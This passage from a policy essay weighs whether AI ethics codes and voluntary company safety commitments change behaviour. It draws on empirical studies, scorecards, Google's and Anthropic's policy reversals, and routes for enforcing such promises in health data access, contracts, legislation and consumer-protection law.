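The defenders' argument depends on codes changing behaviour, and researchers have tried to test whether they do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 dilemmas about matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company. Roughly half read that its culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and saw a short version of the code. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

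The experiment has limits. Participants answered an online questionnaire, so nobody could reward or punish them for their choices, and the comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small effect. It also tested only the effect of reading a code once, and defenders of principles have much more than that in mind. But Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of research on professional behaviour that also found no discernible effect on unethical conduct from the mere existence of a code. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

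One dilemma in the experiment resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software helped diesel cars cheat on emissions tests. None of the nineteen students who recognised the scandal chose to write the cheating software, while some of the others did. This may be because conscientious students are more likely to follow the news. Still, teaching developers about the American cost algorithm might influence their decisions more than giving them a list of principles.

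Researchers who already work in health do not seem to put fairness into practice often either. Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab (2026), in *From Awareness to Action*, interviewed four experts and then surveyed 73 researchers in the Netherlands who use machine learning in public health. Respondents tended to rank first that a model's recommendations should not be worse for any income group, which is close to the anti-inequity condition. Most (84%) would give up some accuracy for fairness. Yet 72% did little or nothing to reduce bias in their projects, and 81% little or nothing to monitor fairness. Two-thirds ran sensitivity analyses, but only 14% used formal measures of fairness. About half worked somewhere with no training programme on fairness.

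Altamirano and colleagues treat these figures as exploratory because there is no full list of such researchers to sample from. The respondents also described their own work, so the results probably look better than their actual practice. They mainly lacked training and routine, which a new declaration would not provide.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and assesses each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make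 up a trained model.

A company can score low because it didn't disclose what it did, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. A high score doesn't show that a company acted because of its promise. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps to advertise them, but only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better, in which case those companies had partly promised to do what they were already doing.

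Even detailed promises can be hard to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' plans for managing catastrophic risks from AI against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not due only to an impossible standard. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they have kept their word. These plans cover dangers such as biological weapons and have little to do with health inequity, but they are far more specific than most promises about fairness.

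The latest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven reviewers graded nine companies in July. Anthropic got the best mark, a C+, and three companies failed. The 37 indicators reflect the institute's aim of reducing large-scale risks from AI. They include user privacy, but not access to health records or the sharing of benefits. One of the main findings was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put anything durable in its place.

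### When the issuer changes its mind

An organisation can change the principles it sets for itself. In 2018 Google's employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to help weapons systems identify targets. Google left the project and promised not to build AI for weapons designed to hurt people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 it removed both promises, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

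When a reporter asked about the change, a spokesperson referred to a blog post that did not mention the old promises. In the post, two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, described a global competition for leadership in AI and increasingly complex geopolitics. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and supports national security. This explains why Google might want military work, but not why it dropped a promise about surveillance that breaks international norms. That change could matter to patients too, because health records can help an agency find people, as the Medicaid case shows.

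Anthropic gave a much fuller explanation when it changed its policy on 24 February 2026. It had originally committed to pause the development of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. It gave three reasons for restructuring the policy:

- **Uncertain thresholds:** its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer easily show that the risk is low, but these tests do not prove that it is high.
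- **Politics:** governments had moved slowly on safety and given priority to competitiveness and growth.
- **Limits on one company:** the strictest safeguards might be impossible without help from governments and other developers.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, describes the main justification as a collective action problem, because the danger depends on what every leading developer does. An executive put it more bluntly in a TIME interview quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, questioning whether unilateral commitments made sense when competitors are "blazing ahead".

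Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. It had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

Some promises ought to change, and it is better to revise one openly than to break it quietly. Anthropic's argument also has some merit, since a pause by one company might achieve little if its rivals carried on. But rivals were always likely to carry on. A promise to pause matters only when a company stands to lose something by pausing, and competition is a large part of why it would lose. If a company can withdraw its promise for that reason, outsiders have little reason to rely on it. The argument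 is a better reason to pass a law that binds every company than to trust any one of them.

The collective action argument is weaker for most promises about health data. Suppose a company has promised cheap licences to poor hospitals and then learns that a competitor charges everyone the full price. The competitor's pricing doesn't justify breaking the promise, because the company would lose few sales by keeping it and the hospitals' patients would benefit whatever the competitor did.

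### Turning a promise into a duty

A promise can be enforced only if its wording is precise enough to show when the company has broken it and somebody has the power to act. For the model that warns doctors about treatable infections, "We avoid unfair bias" would be hard for a court to enforce because it is so vague. A hospital could instead require the developer to test the model on patients from three hospitals that did not supply training data, report how many infections it misses in each income group, and refund the licence fee if the gap between groups exceeds an agreed limit.

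The simplest place for such a term is the contract under which a hospital buys the model. But patients are not party to that contract, so enforcement is usually up to the hospital, and a small hospital may not have the staff to repeat the test. A national health service that buys for hundreds of hospitals could write the term once and pay for one proper test. Purchasing contracts can also influence companies that trained their models on private records from abroad, over which a public data access body has no influence.

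An access permit is granted before the company has built anything, and it can cover what happens to both the records and the product. It can also protect patients if the company changes its mind. If an access body has the legal power to require affordable licences and writes them into the permit, the company must still provide them after deleting the promise from its website.

A public authority can turn a company's mission into specific terms. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AI benefits all of humanity. When it restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that left its nonprofit in control of the new for-profit company. One term required the nonprofit to add, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI did so about six weeks before the deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that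 is very critical of the company. The campaigners complain that OpenAI has met the minimum but not the intent, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. Anyone can check the appointment, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI puts its mission before profit, which remains a matter of opinion.

Legislators can also make companies liable for their own promises. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published safety framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company can be fined for breaking a promise, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. A law can partly avoid this by setting a minimum for what companies must promise.

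Consumer-protection law similarly punishes companies whose claims mislead their customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 BetterHelp, an online counselling service, agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle FTC charges that it had shared users' health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private.

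The FTC has begun to look at AI companies too. In July 2023 it was investigating OpenAI and demanded the company's advertisements and public statements about its products' abilities and accuracy, along with any disclosures of their limitations and risks, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's note *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*. Such a demand does not mean that the company deceived anyone. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven chatbot makers, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor their products' effects on children, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) reports. The FTC has also proposed a policy statement under which a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its AI's answers for undisclosed ideological purposes.

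These inquiries could test what companies have told users about their products' accuracy and risks, perhaps including the accuracy of their health advice. They do not seem to cover whether a product serves the public or reaches poorer patients, and consumer law is poorly suited to those questions. A company does not deceive anyone by charging high prices if it never promised affordable ones. A patient whose hospital record was used to train a model may never have been the company's customer or read its claims.

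### Whether health data principles do better

Health data principles have an advantage over AI declarations because a data holder can refuse to release the records. In the Dutch survey, 68% of respondents said access to data made machine learning difficult and 41% named legal or regulatory problems, which suggests that control over access matters. Researchers need data, so they cannot avoid the rules on access, but they can skip a fairness check and still publish. If access depended on the check, more of them would probably do it. None of these studies compares projects with and without such a condition, so this remains a reasonable guess.

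Access bodies can enforce only the principles they apply, and the European permit criteria leave out equity. A data holder may also want a deal as much as the company does, as the Royal Free seems to have done with DeepMind.

Public bodies can also break their promises, as the American government did with Medicaid patients. Google's reversal on surveillance was milder, since the company had only reserved its freedom to act. Patients are safer when a statute or court order sets the limit than when a company or public body states it on a website.

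An access body could make good use of AI ethics declarations by asking applicants to apply their own principles to the project. A company that promises to avoid unfair bias would have to state which groups it will test for bias and what error rates it will accept, and the body would write the answers into the permit. A sincere company would lose little by this. The body would still need its own minimum terms, because otherwise companies that had promised little would get permits with few conditions.

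Threatening to withhold data works only on organisations that will need more of it. Developers of lung-scan software, for example, need new images whenever hospitals change their scanners, so when they return, the access body can check whether they kept their commitments. A company that needs the records only once has much less reason to fear losing access, so its permit should include a financial penalty.
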